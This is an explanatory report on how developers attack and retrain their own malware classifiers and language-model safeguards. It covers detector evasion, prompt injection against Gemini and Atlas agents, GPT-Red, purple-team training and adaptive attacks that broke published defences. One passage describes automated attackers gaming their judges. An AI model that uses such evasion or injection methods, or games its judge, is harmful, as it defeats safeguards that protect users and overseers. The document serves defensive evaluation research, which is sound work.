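One person can do this work on a small scale. Will Schroeder, a researcher at the security company SpecterOps, built three detectors for disguised scripts in PowerShell, a scripting language that comes with Windows, then attacked them with full access. In SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 2* (2022), he describes looking up which of the 446 features pushed each detector's score towards "normal" and padding a disguised script with meaningless text that raised those features. He evaded the linear model at once and the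 neural network after a few changes, but the boosted decision trees took many more. The trees were also the most accurate on ordinary data, so he would have chosen them for real use.

He based this comparison mainly on one test script and warned that other data could give a different result. He also cites another researcher who evaded a boosted-tree malware classifier by changing only a file's timestamp.

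Schroeder also found that standard attack software gave him altered feature values he couldn't turn back into working scripts. SpecterOps' *Learning Machine Learning Part 3* (2022) describes his solution, which was to write a set of safe edits and have the computer search for the best combination of edits instead of the best feature values. In 30 minutes, the search produced a working script that was 23% longer and fooled the neural network. The same script also fooled the linear model, but not the trees. He didn't test any repairs, so his exercise covers only the first half of the loop.

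### Retraining, and the drop from 12% to 8%

Some causes suggest a simple repair, such as dropping a feature that attackers can set to any value, but others don't. Kaspersky tried training a second network on the scores of the first, and adding random noise to the training data, but its attack still worked after both. A third method, which flagged files with unstable scores, caught half of the attacked files but also flagged about 10% of the unaltered ones.

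Anderson and colleagues used adversarial training, the usual repair. They added the 1,543 evasive ransomware files from the table to the original 100,000 training files and retrained the detector. Then they ran the ransomware attacker on the 200 held-back files again. Its evasion rate fell from 12% to 8%, which they describe in the paper's abstract as making the attack 33% less effective.

The test used at most 200 files, so 12% is about 24 files and 8% is about 16, an improvement of only about eight files. If the two rates came from separate samples of 200, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time.

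The researchers used the same files both times, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many files switched from evading the detector to being caught, and how many switched the other way. If eight files switched to being caught and none switched back, chance would be an unlikely explanation. If 14 switched to being caught and six switched the other way, the net gain would still be eight, but chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in nine. The paper gives only the totals, not the number that switched each way. Many of the attacker's edits also contain random details, so some files would probably have switched on a second run even without retraining.

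It is also unclear what the detector learned, because it had previously seen generic malware and retraining gave it 1,543 more examples of ransomware. Anderson and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting only files that the detector caught in their original form. But the extra ransomware may also have raised the scores of those files, so an attacker would have to lower them further to get below the threshold. Retraining a second detector on the same number of unaltered ransomware files would have shown how much of the gain came from the attacks. The paper also reports no false positive rate for the retrained detector, so some of the gain may have come from flagging more files of every kind, including harmless programs.

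### Traces of the editing tool

Anderson and colleagues edited files with a software library called LIEF, which caused the most important problem they found in their own work. LIEF left traces, including section names that are rare in ordinary programs, and their detector used section names as evidence. All 1,543 new training files had gone through LIEF and were labelled "malicious", so the retrained detector could have learned to recognise LIEF's edits instead of malware.

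Their test could not have exposed this, because the attacker had also used LIEF to edit the held-back files. A detector that had learned to recognize only LIEF's traces would have done well on the test. After release, that detector would have missed malware altered with another tool, and it might have flagged a legitimate company's programs because they had been processed with LIEF.

Whenever developers train a classifier on attacks they made themselves, it may learn the wrong features. Attacks from one source tend to share features unrelated to harm, such as the marks of an editing tool, the wording of a spam template or the habits of a particular tester. These attacks all have the same label in the training data, and a learning algorithm uses whatever separates one label from the other. A tool's marks may be far easier to learn than what makes a program malicious. Anderson and colleagues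 warn that developers could in effect poison their own training data this way.

A developer can keep the detector from treating the tool's traces as a sign of malware by running harmless programs through the same tool and adding them to the training data with the label "harmless". The developer can also test the detector on files altered with a tool that wasn't used in training. If the detector catches far more files from the first tool after retraining but no more from the second, it has probably learned something peculiar to the first. Anderson and colleagues left such checks to others. The problem remained four years later, when Quertier and colleagues were still editing files with LIEF.

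### Attacking the repaired detector afresh

The attacker that scored 8% had trained against the old detector and had no chance to adapt to the new one. A real attacker would keep trying. *Mal-D2GAN* (2025) retrained several detectors five times on the output of an attacking program, after which the detectors caught all of its old attacks. The paper then retrained the attacking program too, and a random forest (a detector built from many decision trees) caught only 0.29% of the new attacks.

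The result also depended on which program generated the attacks. When the researchers repeated the exercise with two older attack programs, the random forest caught 17% of the new attacks from one and 100% from the other. A developer who had used only the second program, the weakest of the three, would have concluded that the repair was complete.

In each of 15 rounds, McFadden and colleagues trained a new attacker from scratch against the current detector, added every new evasive file the attacker found to the training data, and retrained the detector. With a fixed amount of search, the number of new evasions fell sharply after five rounds. When the researchers instead doubled the search effort every five rounds, the attackers kept finding new evasions to the end, so the earlier drop did not show that the detector had become secure. Developers who report finding few new evasions in their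 latest round should therefore also report how much search effort they used.

Full access to a classifier doesn't guarantee the strongest attack. Kaspersky trained substitute networks with different designs and data, attacked those, and tried the resulting attacks on its original network. Some worked better than the attacks it had designed with direct access to the original.

### CrowdStrike's account of its own pipeline

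CrowdStrike's *Leveraging the Dark Side* (2023) describes a similar loop at a company that sells malware detection. Its "Adversarial Pipeline" contains programs that alter malicious files of different types, using attacks from the company's own researchers and from published work. For example, one of these programs can add a megabyte of random English words to a file. CrowdStrike says the pipeline can quickly generate millions of different files that run as programs, rather than just lists of features.

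In one experiment, the company added more and more of these files to a detector's training data, and the true positive rate rose from 80% to 90% at a fixed false positive rate, which would halve the number of missed files. This is a better measurement than Anderson and colleagues' 8% because, with the false positive rate fixed, the detector can't have improved just by flagging more files of every kind.

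CrowdStrike does not state the false positive rate, though, only that the improvement appeared across a wide range of rates. A gain at 1% would be much less useful to its customers than the same gain at 0.001%. It describes the test files as a subset chosen to resemble real-world samples, but does not say how many there were or where the attacks in the test came from. If the same programs altered both the training files and the test files, the detector may have learned to recognize traces those programs leave. CrowdStrike also doesn't mention a fresh attack on the retrained detector. The figures are encouraging, but an outsider can't tell how much of the gain would hold against a real attacker.

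The company has since automated both attack and defense in a related system called SafeMind. Techzine reports that one AI model looks for vulnerabilities and ways to attack, another tries to remove the risks, and the results of each round feed into the next. The same questions about fresh attacks and shared blind spots apply when both models come from one developer, even though SafeMind does not test a malware classifier.

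### The rest of the pipeline

A malware classifier is usually one part of a larger system, and an attacker can bypass it. Gmail uses a model called Magika to help identify an attachment's type, so that it can send the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDFs or Windows programs. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind, attacked Magika with Gmail's permission.

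Researchers tested seven common file formats and found that changing 13 bytes was enough to make Magika misidentify 90% of the files without making them invalid. They then altered a malicious PDF to fool Magika, removed its file extension, got past some simpler checks, and sent it through Gmail to their own account. Further attacks on the PDF scanner would not have uncovered this weakness, because Gmail never sent the file to that scanner.

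Adversarial training made Magika less accurate on ordinary files. When the researchers trained it on attacks that changed up to 10 bytes, its accuracy on those files fell from 99% to 97%. With 15 bytes, it fell below 90%. They instead scrambled the model's input with a secret key, and Google built this defense into Gmail. Attackers practising on the public version of Magika would now need to change about 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time, even with a great deal of computing power. Someone who obtained both the key and the private model could still defeat the defense.

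Other parts of the system can catch attacks that the classifier misses. Some companies use a drift detector, a second model that looks for files unlike those in the classifier's training data and sends them to human analysts. Yang, Lie and Papernot studied attacks on both models together in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier judged the file harmless and the drift detector did not place it among the 500 most unusual files.

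Against the classifier alone, larger changes generally worked better. With a drift detector called CADE added, making already large changes even larger could reduce the attacker's overall success. CADE measures how far a file is from the centre of each known class, and heavily altered files ended up far from both malicious and harmless programs. Another drift detector, Transcendent, responded differently because it measures distance from the boundary between the two classes. A file far on the harmless side can therefore look like a typical harmless file, however strange it is in other ways.

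A red team that attacks only the classifier may therefore collect the wrong files. If the company uses CADE, analysts would have seen many of the most heavily altered files anyway, while subtler files that get past both the classifier and CADE may be missing from the retraining data. Yang and colleagues changed feature values rather than working programs, and allowed changes to only 17 of the 2,381 features in their Windows data, so the size of the effect could differ with real files. The red team can measure it by running its attacks through the whole system and recording which part stops each one.

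### Deciding whether to release it

To decide whether to release a detector, the developer needs to test it with attacks that had no influence on training, and new files alone are not enough. Anderson and colleagues' 200 test files were new to the detector, but the attacker, the kinds of change and the editing library were the same as in training. A stricter test also keeps some kinds of change and at least one tool out of training.

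McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors with only half of the available changes. Attackers limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time on average, but attackers who could use all the changes succeeded 91.3% of the time. A developer who had tested only with the first half would have badly overestimated the detectors' robustness.

The developer then compares the candidate with the current version on ordinary malware, harmless files and the withheld attacks, with both set to the same false positive rate. Even at the same overall rate, the new version may flag different harmless programs, including one that an important customer depends on. CrowdStrike describes surprise false positives and false negatives as a frequent problem with classifiers, and has developed a training method to make its releases more stable.

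If a withheld attack succeeds and the developer can't accept the risk, the developer can use that attack to guide another repair, but then needs a new withheld attack for the next release decision.

The loop has to continue after release, because malware changes and detectors need updates. In a simulation covering three years, McFadden and colleagues updated their hardened detectors monthly with new files. The detectors became much better at catching new malware, but the average success rate of attackers with full access rose from 0.1% to 19.4%. When the researchers added a round of attack and retraining to each update, the rate was 0.6%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary files. But they did not retrain the attackers during the simulation, so the 0.6% is open to the same objection as Anderson and colleagues' 8%.

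## How the same loop is run on language-model safeguards

Developers attack the safeguards around a language model with much the same loop they use on a malware classifier. The target may be a separate filter that reads prompts and replies, or the model itself, which developers train to refuse harmful requests and ignore planted instructions. Attacks are much easier to make with text than with program files, but their success is harder to judge.

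### Free text and written policies

Because a prompt is ordinary text, another language model can write the attack, read the target's reply and try a new wording.

Deciding what counts as harm is harder for a language-model safeguard than for a malware detector. Running ransomware in a sandbox will usually show whether it encrypts a victim's files. Whether a chatbot's answer about household chemicals is harmful depends on the developer's written policy, and two careful readers can apply the same rule differently. When the developer changes the policy, some of the old labels become wrong.

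With prompt injection, harm depends on who wrote the instruction. "Send this file to Anna" is a normal request from a user but an attack if a stranger has hidden it in a web page, so a filter can't classify it correctly from the sentence alone.

Developers therefore need a way to judge every attempt. People are too slow to read hundreds of thousands of replies, so developers mostly use an automated judge, which may be a fixed program or another language model.

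### When the judge is wrong

Suppose s is the share of attacks that really work, a is the share of working attacks that the judge recognises, and b is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then

reported success rate = s × a + (1 − s) × b

The table shows the result for an invented judge with a = 90% and b = 5%.

| True success rate | Reported success rate | Share of reported successes that are real |
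| --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 39% | 92% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 0% | 5% | 0% |

This judge is close to accurate for a weak safeguard but greatly overstates the rate for a strong one. If repairs cut the true rate from 10% to 1%, the reported rate falls only from 13.5% to 5.9%.

The judge's errors also enter the training data. If 1% of attacks actually succeed, about 85% of the "successful attacks" that the developer collects for retraining are really failures, and a filter trained on them may learn to block harmless exchanges. If the developer also trains on exchanges that the judge passed, some working attacks are labeled "safe", and the filter may learn to allow them.

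Developers can correct the attack success rate reported by the judge, r, by having people check a sample of its verdicts. They use the sample to estimate a, the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successful, and b, the share of failed attacks that it marks as successful. The corrected rate is s = (r − b) / (a − b). These estimates can go out of date when an attacker learns from the judge's verdicts, because it earns the same reward for fooling the judge as for fooling the model.

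OpenAI ran into this problem with the automated attacker described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). In one exercise, the target was told to use no emoji or special symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program would count the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit ambiguous cases like this, so a fixed program can also be a poor judge. For jailbreaks, their judge scores how close a reply comes to the most harmful possible answer. An attacker could score well by putting harmful text in the prompt and asking only for a translation, so the researchers reject such attempts.

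In some systems, the same judge's labels train both the attacker and the defender. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) has one model play the two roles in turn. According to *MAGIC* (2026), an outside judge labels the prompts and replies, and the model learns from those labels in both roles. A mistaken label can therefore teach the model both a useless attack and a needless refusal.

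Google DeepMind avoided much of this problem by choosing a goal that a program can check. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, count an attack as successful only if Gemini calls a function that sends a user's private data to the attacker. They had tried grading partial progress with a model, but it had trouble ranking the replies. For example, Gemini often addressed an email to the attacker but put a placeholder where the private data should have been. The strict test makes false successes unlikely, but it counts a leak in the wrong format as a failed attack.

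### From Purple Llama to training both sides

Kalin and colleagues applied the term "purple team" to machine learning in 2021. Meta used it for language models in December 2023, when *Announcing Purple Llama* introduced a collection of free safety tools. The first release included CyberSec Eval, a set of tests that measure how often a model suggests insecure code and how readily it helps with cyberattacks. It also included Llama Guard, a classifier for filtering a model's inputs and outputs. Meta said that reducing the risks of generative AI takes both attack and defence.

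Meta's Purple Llama included a set of attack tests, CyberSec Eval, and a defensive filter, Llama Guard. CyberSec Eval tested language models, not Llama Guard, and the announcement described no loop between the two, such as using failures on the tests to retrain the filter. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) was disappointed that the launch material mentioned prompt injection only once and wrongly described it as an attempt to get around content restrictions.

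Researchers in Hong Kong turned the term into a training procedure. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Purple-teaming LLMs with Adversarial Defender Training*, started with two copies of Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, a small open model, and made one the attacker and the other the defender. They also collected 200 prompts on seven topics, such as insults and physical harm. Each round had three steps:

1. The attacker tried to get the defender to say something that broke a safety rule. They talked for three turns, and the attacker could adjust to each reply.
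2. A judge called ShieldLM labelled every reply safe or unsafe and explained why. The researchers had first tried GPT-4, but it kept refusing to judge.
3. The attacker learned to prefer prompts that had drawn unsafe replies. The defender learned to reproduce the judge's labels and explanations.

The researchers did not train the defender to write safe replies. They expected that as it got better at recognising unsafe replies, it would also write fewer of them. They ran two full rounds, then a third for the defender only. A round took about four and a half hours on four graphics cards.

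They tested every defender against every attacker on 56 new prompts, with three attempts per prompt. The table shows the share of prompts for which at least one attempt got an unsafe reply within three turns.

| Defender | Original attacker | Attacker after round 1 | Attacker after round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 20% | 54% | 89% |
| After round 1 | 20% | 54% | 86% |
| After round 2 | 16% | 34% | 66% |
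| After round 3 | 9% | 32% | 61% |

Training the defender reduced the strongest attacker's success rate from 89% to 61%. But the attacker improved faster than the defender. It succeeded on 20% of the prompts when both were untrained, 54% when both had one round of training, and 66% when both had two. No attacker trained against the final defender, so one that did might have done better than 61%. Anderson and colleagues' 8% for malware is uncertain for the same reason.

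The result looks much better when counted by reply instead of by prompt. Against the strongest attacker, the share of unsafe replies fell from 35% to 12%. The count by prompt is also very sensitive to judging errors, because the judge scores up to nine replies per prompt and one mistake can make the whole prompt count as a failure. If a judge wrongly marked 2% of safe replies as unsafe, and its errors were independent, a perfect defender would still seem to fail on about 17% of prompts. Zhou and colleagues name no separate judge for these tests. If they used ShieldLM again, the defender had learned to copy its judge's labels, and both could have missed the same unsafe replies.

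After training, the defender was also better at screening its own replies. When the researchers let each model withhold replies it classified as unsafe, the strongest attacker succeeded on 27% of prompts against the original model and 21% against the final one. With this screening, the original model rejected 39% of queries and the final one only 11%.

Some later work still uses "purple teaming" in this narrower sense. *PIPETTE* (2026) uses the term for a process that adds every prompt injection scored as successful to the defender's training data.

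### Google's programme for Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini as an agent, meaning a model that can use tools such as email. In a typical test, a user asks Gemini to summarise the latest email, which contains a hidden instruction to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The team found its first successful attacks by hand, but automated the work because it could not keep up with new versions of the model manually.

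Three methods searched for injections that would make Gemini call a function the attacker wanted. In the first, one model proposed injections and another suggested improvements. The second method added random text to an injection and kept whatever helped. Both used the probability that Gemini would make the desired call. The third used only Gemini's output and measured how far it was from that call. Each injection also had to work across many invented conversations, because a real attacker would not know what the user had discussed with Gemini. In every setting tested, at least one method found an injection that worked in more than 70% of conversations with an undefended Gemini 2.0. A highly successful injection cost less than $10 to create.

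To turn these injections into training data, the researchers used another program to write thousands of variations. For each one, they got a good reply for Gemini to learn from by adding a warning to the prompt and letting Gemini try again. A classifier then kept only the replies that did what the user had asked and ignored the injection. This classifier was another judge, and Gemini would have been trained on any bad reply it passed.

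The researchers used this data in developing Gemini 2.5. They included the email function in training but not the calendar function, then ran new searches against the finished model. The table shows how often the best injection from each search worked.

| Search method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Output only | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
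| Two models | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Random text | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell by 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%, though Shi and colleagues report this as a reduction of about 47%. But an attacker would use whichever method worked best, and in the calendar test the best method still succeeded 94.6% of the time.

Before these new searches, the team had tried 1,799 prompts containing injections made for Gemini 2.0. Their success rate fell from 92% on Gemini 2.0 to 18% on Gemini 2.5. The researchers say that if they had stopped there, they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness. This is strong evidence for testing a repaired system with new attacks, because one team tried both the old and new attacks on the same model.

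The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 was a new and more capable model. Shi and colleagues suspect that its greater capability made natural-language attacks harder to stop. Adding a warning to the prompt reduced the 94.6% success rate to 6.2%. The same warning had already held the output-only attack to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, without any special training, so most of the protection in this test probably came from the warning. The warning might also interfere when users want Gemini to share private information with someone they trust.

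The published rates are for the model without the other protections in Google's products. The researchers left out tests with other goals, such as making payments, and said the general trends were similar. Google DeepMind (2025) says its internal team "constantly attacks Gemini", but neither account includes a retraining schedule.

By April 2026, Google was describing a wider process for Workspace, its email and office apps, in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026). In this process, attacks come from human testers, automated testing, outside researchers who earn rewards for reporting them, and public disclosures. Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates and add it to a catalogue. They then generate variations and use them to retrain filters, refine the instructions given to language-model judges and make Gemini itself more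 resistant to attack.

Google measures a new defence by simulating attacks on apps such as Gmail and Docs with the defence turned on and then off. This shows what each defence adds, which the comparison of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 could not. Google keeps separate examples for training and validation, but Gavish doesn't say whether variations of the same attack can appear in both sets. If they can, the results will look better than they would against a new kind of attack. He also gives no success rates.

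### OpenAI's programme for Atlas, and GPT-Red

OpenAI's Atlas is a web browser with an agent that can click, type and read pages for its user. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning. Before committing to an injection, the attacker can test it in a simulator that shows how the browser agent would respond, including its full reasoning and every action. OpenAI does not show outsiders that reasoning, so its attacker has much more information than theirs. The attacker can see where a failed attempt went wrong, which helps it develop long attacks that can take the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps.

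When the attacker finds a new class of injection, OpenAI trains an updated agent on it, giving priority to attacks that still work. One such discovery led to a retrained model that OpenAI had sent to all Atlas users by December 2025. The company also uses attack records to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it gives the agent and other protections, and it imitates attacks it sees outsiders use. OpenAI calls the process continuous but doesn't say how often it retrains the agent or how long a repair takes. It published no attack success rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the December update helped.

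OpenAI published far more in July 2026 about GPT-Red, a stronger attacker. In the main training run, GPT-Red and a varied group of defenders were trained at the same time. GPT-Red earned a reward when an injection worked, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. The defenders were varied because, in early experiments with a single defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues also limited what GPT-Red could change, for instance to one search result, and gave no reward for attacks that broke the limits.

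Dylan Hunn, one of GPT-Red's creators, says in MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* (2026) that GPT-Red is extremely persistent in exploring an attack once it has found one. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) reports that it found working injections against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers on the same set. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

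OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released that month. It trained the model on the weaker half of one set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept whole collections of tasks out of training, including all tasks in which an agent writes software. This was stricter than most tests of malware classifiers, where training and test attacks often came from the same tools.

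The results varied widely between tests. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the chat. On the withheld indirect attacks, which arrive in material such as web pages and files, it passed between just over 50% and 89% of cases. Some of the remaining failures may be the judge's mistakes. Wallace and colleagues say that wrong labels, ambiguous cases and scoring errors sometimes prevent any model from reaching 100%. In a test with attacks written by people, they checked the only attack reported as successful by hand and found that the judge had made a mistake. Checking every reported success is practical when there are so few, but it can't find successful attacks that the judge missed.

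In another test, GPT-Red could adapt its attack by querying GPT-5.6 repeatedly and revising its injections, but fewer than 4% of attempts worked. GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do better. OpenAI expects each more robust model to help it train a stronger attacker. It has repeated this larger loop, using earlier versions of GPT-Red in training every production model since GPT-5.2, according to Wallace and colleagues, or since GPT-5.3, according to OpenAI's summary.

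### One pass or continuous hardening

Some developers attack and retrain only once. *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026) reports one such round on three open models. After retraining, the attack success rate on Granite fell from 100% to between 34% and 76%, depending on the test. Qwen's rates fell from 49–91% to 8–31%, while Llama's fell by no more than three percentage points. Granite also caught 397 of 400 malicious prompts, up from 146, but it flagged 26 of 400 harmless prompts, up from 8.

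A single pass like this takes little effort and gives a clear before-and-after comparison. But any attack that still works can keep working until the developer runs another round, and attackers will keep inventing new ones. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* makes this objection to the usual practice of collecting known bad prompts and training a model to refuse them.

Continuous hardening lets developers learn from attacks they did not think of themselves. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. It said it would keep running automated attacks after release, and that it reproduces each reported jailbreak, applies a fix and tests again.

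Developers can also make some repairs without waiting for a new model. In Workspace, Google can edit a configuration file to block a particular text pattern or change which tools Gemini may use in sequence. Gavish describes these as quick "point fixes" for immediate threats, while retraining takes longer. Retraining is still necessary because a blocked pattern probably won't stop an attacker who rewords the injection.

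Frequent updates give a developer more chances to make something worse. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, a conference talk about a prompt filter, describes how the speakers continuously attack their live filter with AI agents, then retrain it on verified failures and on legitimate prompts that it wrongly blocked. They release a new version only if it still catches enough harmful prompts and keeps false positives within a set limit. The agents produce so many findings that separating real failures from false alarms is a problem in itself.

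## The critics' case: a developer's own failed attacks prove little

A successful attack proves that a detector has a weakness, but a failed attack is harder to interpret because the detector may be strong, or the attacker may have been unskilled, in a hurry or looking in the wrong place. Critics accept that self-attack helps developers find faults, but they object when a developer presents a low attack success rate as evidence that the detector is secure. Their main evidence is published defences that passed their developers' tests and then failed other people's.

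### The record of broken defences

The early evidence comes mostly from image recognition, where researchers were trying to stop adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for a person to care about but enough to make a model give the wrong answer. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 defences that leading machine-learning conferences had recently accepted. Every defence lost much of the accuracy that its authors had reported under attack, and most added no robustness.

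Nearly all of the developers had run adaptive attacks on their own defences. Almost nobody did this in 2017, and about a third of defence papers did in 2018. Testing had improved a great deal by 2020, but the defences still failed. Tramèr and colleagues used only well-known tools, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. They contacted the developers of every defence. One group never replied, and all the others agreed that the attacks worked. Tramèr and colleagues picked the 13 defences for variety rather than at random, but they chose them before attacking and reported every result.

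The problem returned with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, rose from a reported 2% to 96%. The team included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so some of the critics were the developers' own colleagues. The team presented the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

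Four of the 12 defences were separate detectors that screen text for injected instructions. The table gives the results for these four and for MELON, which runs the model twice and compares its actions. Each of these five defences protected an agent that used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static attack was a fixed template from AgentDojo, a public set of tests for agents. The adaptive attack was a search program that revised its injections after each attempt, up to 800 times.

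| Defence | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it nearly halved the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed. The researchers say it is unclear whether its advantage would remain at a false positive rate acceptable to users. They checked the successful attacks by hand, so a faulty judge probably doesn't explain these numbers.

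People did better than the search program. In a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, the entrants together beat all 29 combinations of task, model and defence that the program had also attempted. The program beat 69% of them. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each combination and only one had to succeed. The best individual who attempted all 29 beat 75%.

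Nasr and colleagues gave their program the detectors' confidence scores, which many real attackers would never see, and assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power. They wanted to know whether an attacker could break each defence, not how much effort it would take. But the developers' case for self-attack is largely about effort, which the table lets us check roughly. With a defence in place, the median number of queries before the first success rose from 13 to between 20 and 46. The medians leave out the tasks where the program never succeeded, so they understate the effect somewhat. That is more work for the attacker, but a few dozen queries won't deter many people.

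Later tests have found smaller gaps in the same direction. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the best static attack on each of several defences with the best adaptive one. On one small model the average attack success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%, and on another the gap was 11.5 percentage points. Some defences that did very well in the static test let through up to half of the adaptive attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study by Zhan and colleagues in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than 50% of the time against all eight defences tested.

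### Why developers' own tests miss attacks

A developer builds a defence around a guess about how attackers behave, and the same guess tends to shape the developer's tests. MELON, for example, works best if attackers don't know about an instruction hidden in its second run. On one model, Nasr and colleagues' search program beat it 76% of the time without details of how it worked and 95% of the time once they supplied those details. A tester who shared the designer's assumption would have had no reason to try the second attack. Anderson and colleagues' malware detector had a similar problem, because the same editing library produced both its training attacks and its test attacks.

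Developers can make this mistake even when they intend to test adaptively. Tramèr and colleagues found that authors often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

Developers also tend to stop looking for weaknesses once their attacks fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) warns that people who have put a lot of effort into a defence easily come to believe in it, especially after the standard attacks have failed. Attacks often fail only because the tester has made a correctable mistake in applying them. Developers will investigate an attack that succeeds but have little incentive to look for a bug in one that fails.

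Stopping at the first good result makes that result less reliable, too. Suppose a developer tries ten repairs that don't help, so every version still lets through 2% of attacks. The developer tests each version with 100 new attacks and plans to release the first one that stops them all. Each version has a 13% chance of passing, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 76%.

Static attacks can miss a weakness completely. AgentDojo's fixed template never worked against GPT-5 Mini, whether or not the researchers added a defence. Their search program succeeded on 75% of the tasks, both with no defence and with PromptGuard in front of the model. A developer who had run only the static test would have recorded a perfect score for PromptGuard, even though it did not lower the search program's success rate.

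According to *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), the developers of recent defences for web-browsing agents have tried only limited kinds of adaptive attack. One group tested its guard with a single fixed instruction aimed at that guard, and another did not consider attacks tailored to its defence.

Some of the red teamers whom Ren and colleagues interviewed began testing only just before the public release, which leaves little time for a long search. A short search can miss many successful attacks. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that attacks on the most robust model it tested, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded 13% of the time when the attacker had 150 queries and 34% of the time at the largest budget. A team that ran out of time after 150 queries would have reported only the lower rate.

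### What a run of failed attacks can establish

Suppose that a developer's attacks all fail. If each attempt has the same probability p of success, and the attempts are independent, then the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate that is still plausible after n failures, set this probability to 5% and solve for p:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

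The 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. After 300 failures, p is 0.99%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the same rule to surgeons, some of whom claimed that their operations had no complications because they hadn't seen any yet.

A 1% success rate offers little protection if attackers can keep trying. The chance of at least one success in 500 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. The next table repeats the calculation for lower rates and shows how many failures a developer would need to see to rule out each one.

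| Success rate per attempt | Failures needed to rule it out (95% confidence) | Chance of a success in 100 attempts | In 500 attempts | In 5,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | about 300 | 63% | 99.3% | almost 100% |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 10% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 | 1% | 5% | 39% |

An attacker who can make 5,000 attempts is likely to beat a detector that has survived 300, unless each attempt's chance of success is far below 1%, the lowest rate the test could rule out.

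Test attacks are rarely independent, which weakens the developer's result. If the 300 attempts consist of ten rewordings of each of 30 ideas, and rewordings of the same idea nearly always succeed or fail together, then the developer has in effect run about 30 independent tests, and the upper limit rises from 1% to almost 10%.

Dependence between attempts can also help the defender. An average success rate of 1% might mean that every malicious file has a 1% chance of evading detection each time the attacker alters it. It might also mean that 1% of files always get through and the other 99% never do, in which case 500 attempts with a typical file would gain the attacker nothing. Developers can tell these cases apart by attacking the same files repeatedly and counting successes per file as well as per attempt.

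The larger problem is that the limit applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the developer's. Suppose the developer draws attacks from 20 known strategies that all fail, but a 21st would work half the time. Neither 300 attempts nor 300,000 would reveal the 21st strategy, but an attacker who thought of it would need only about two attempts to succeed.

Carlini and colleagues give an extreme example of the difference between sampling and searching. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. Someone searching for a bad input may find it much faster by following clues in the system's behaviour.

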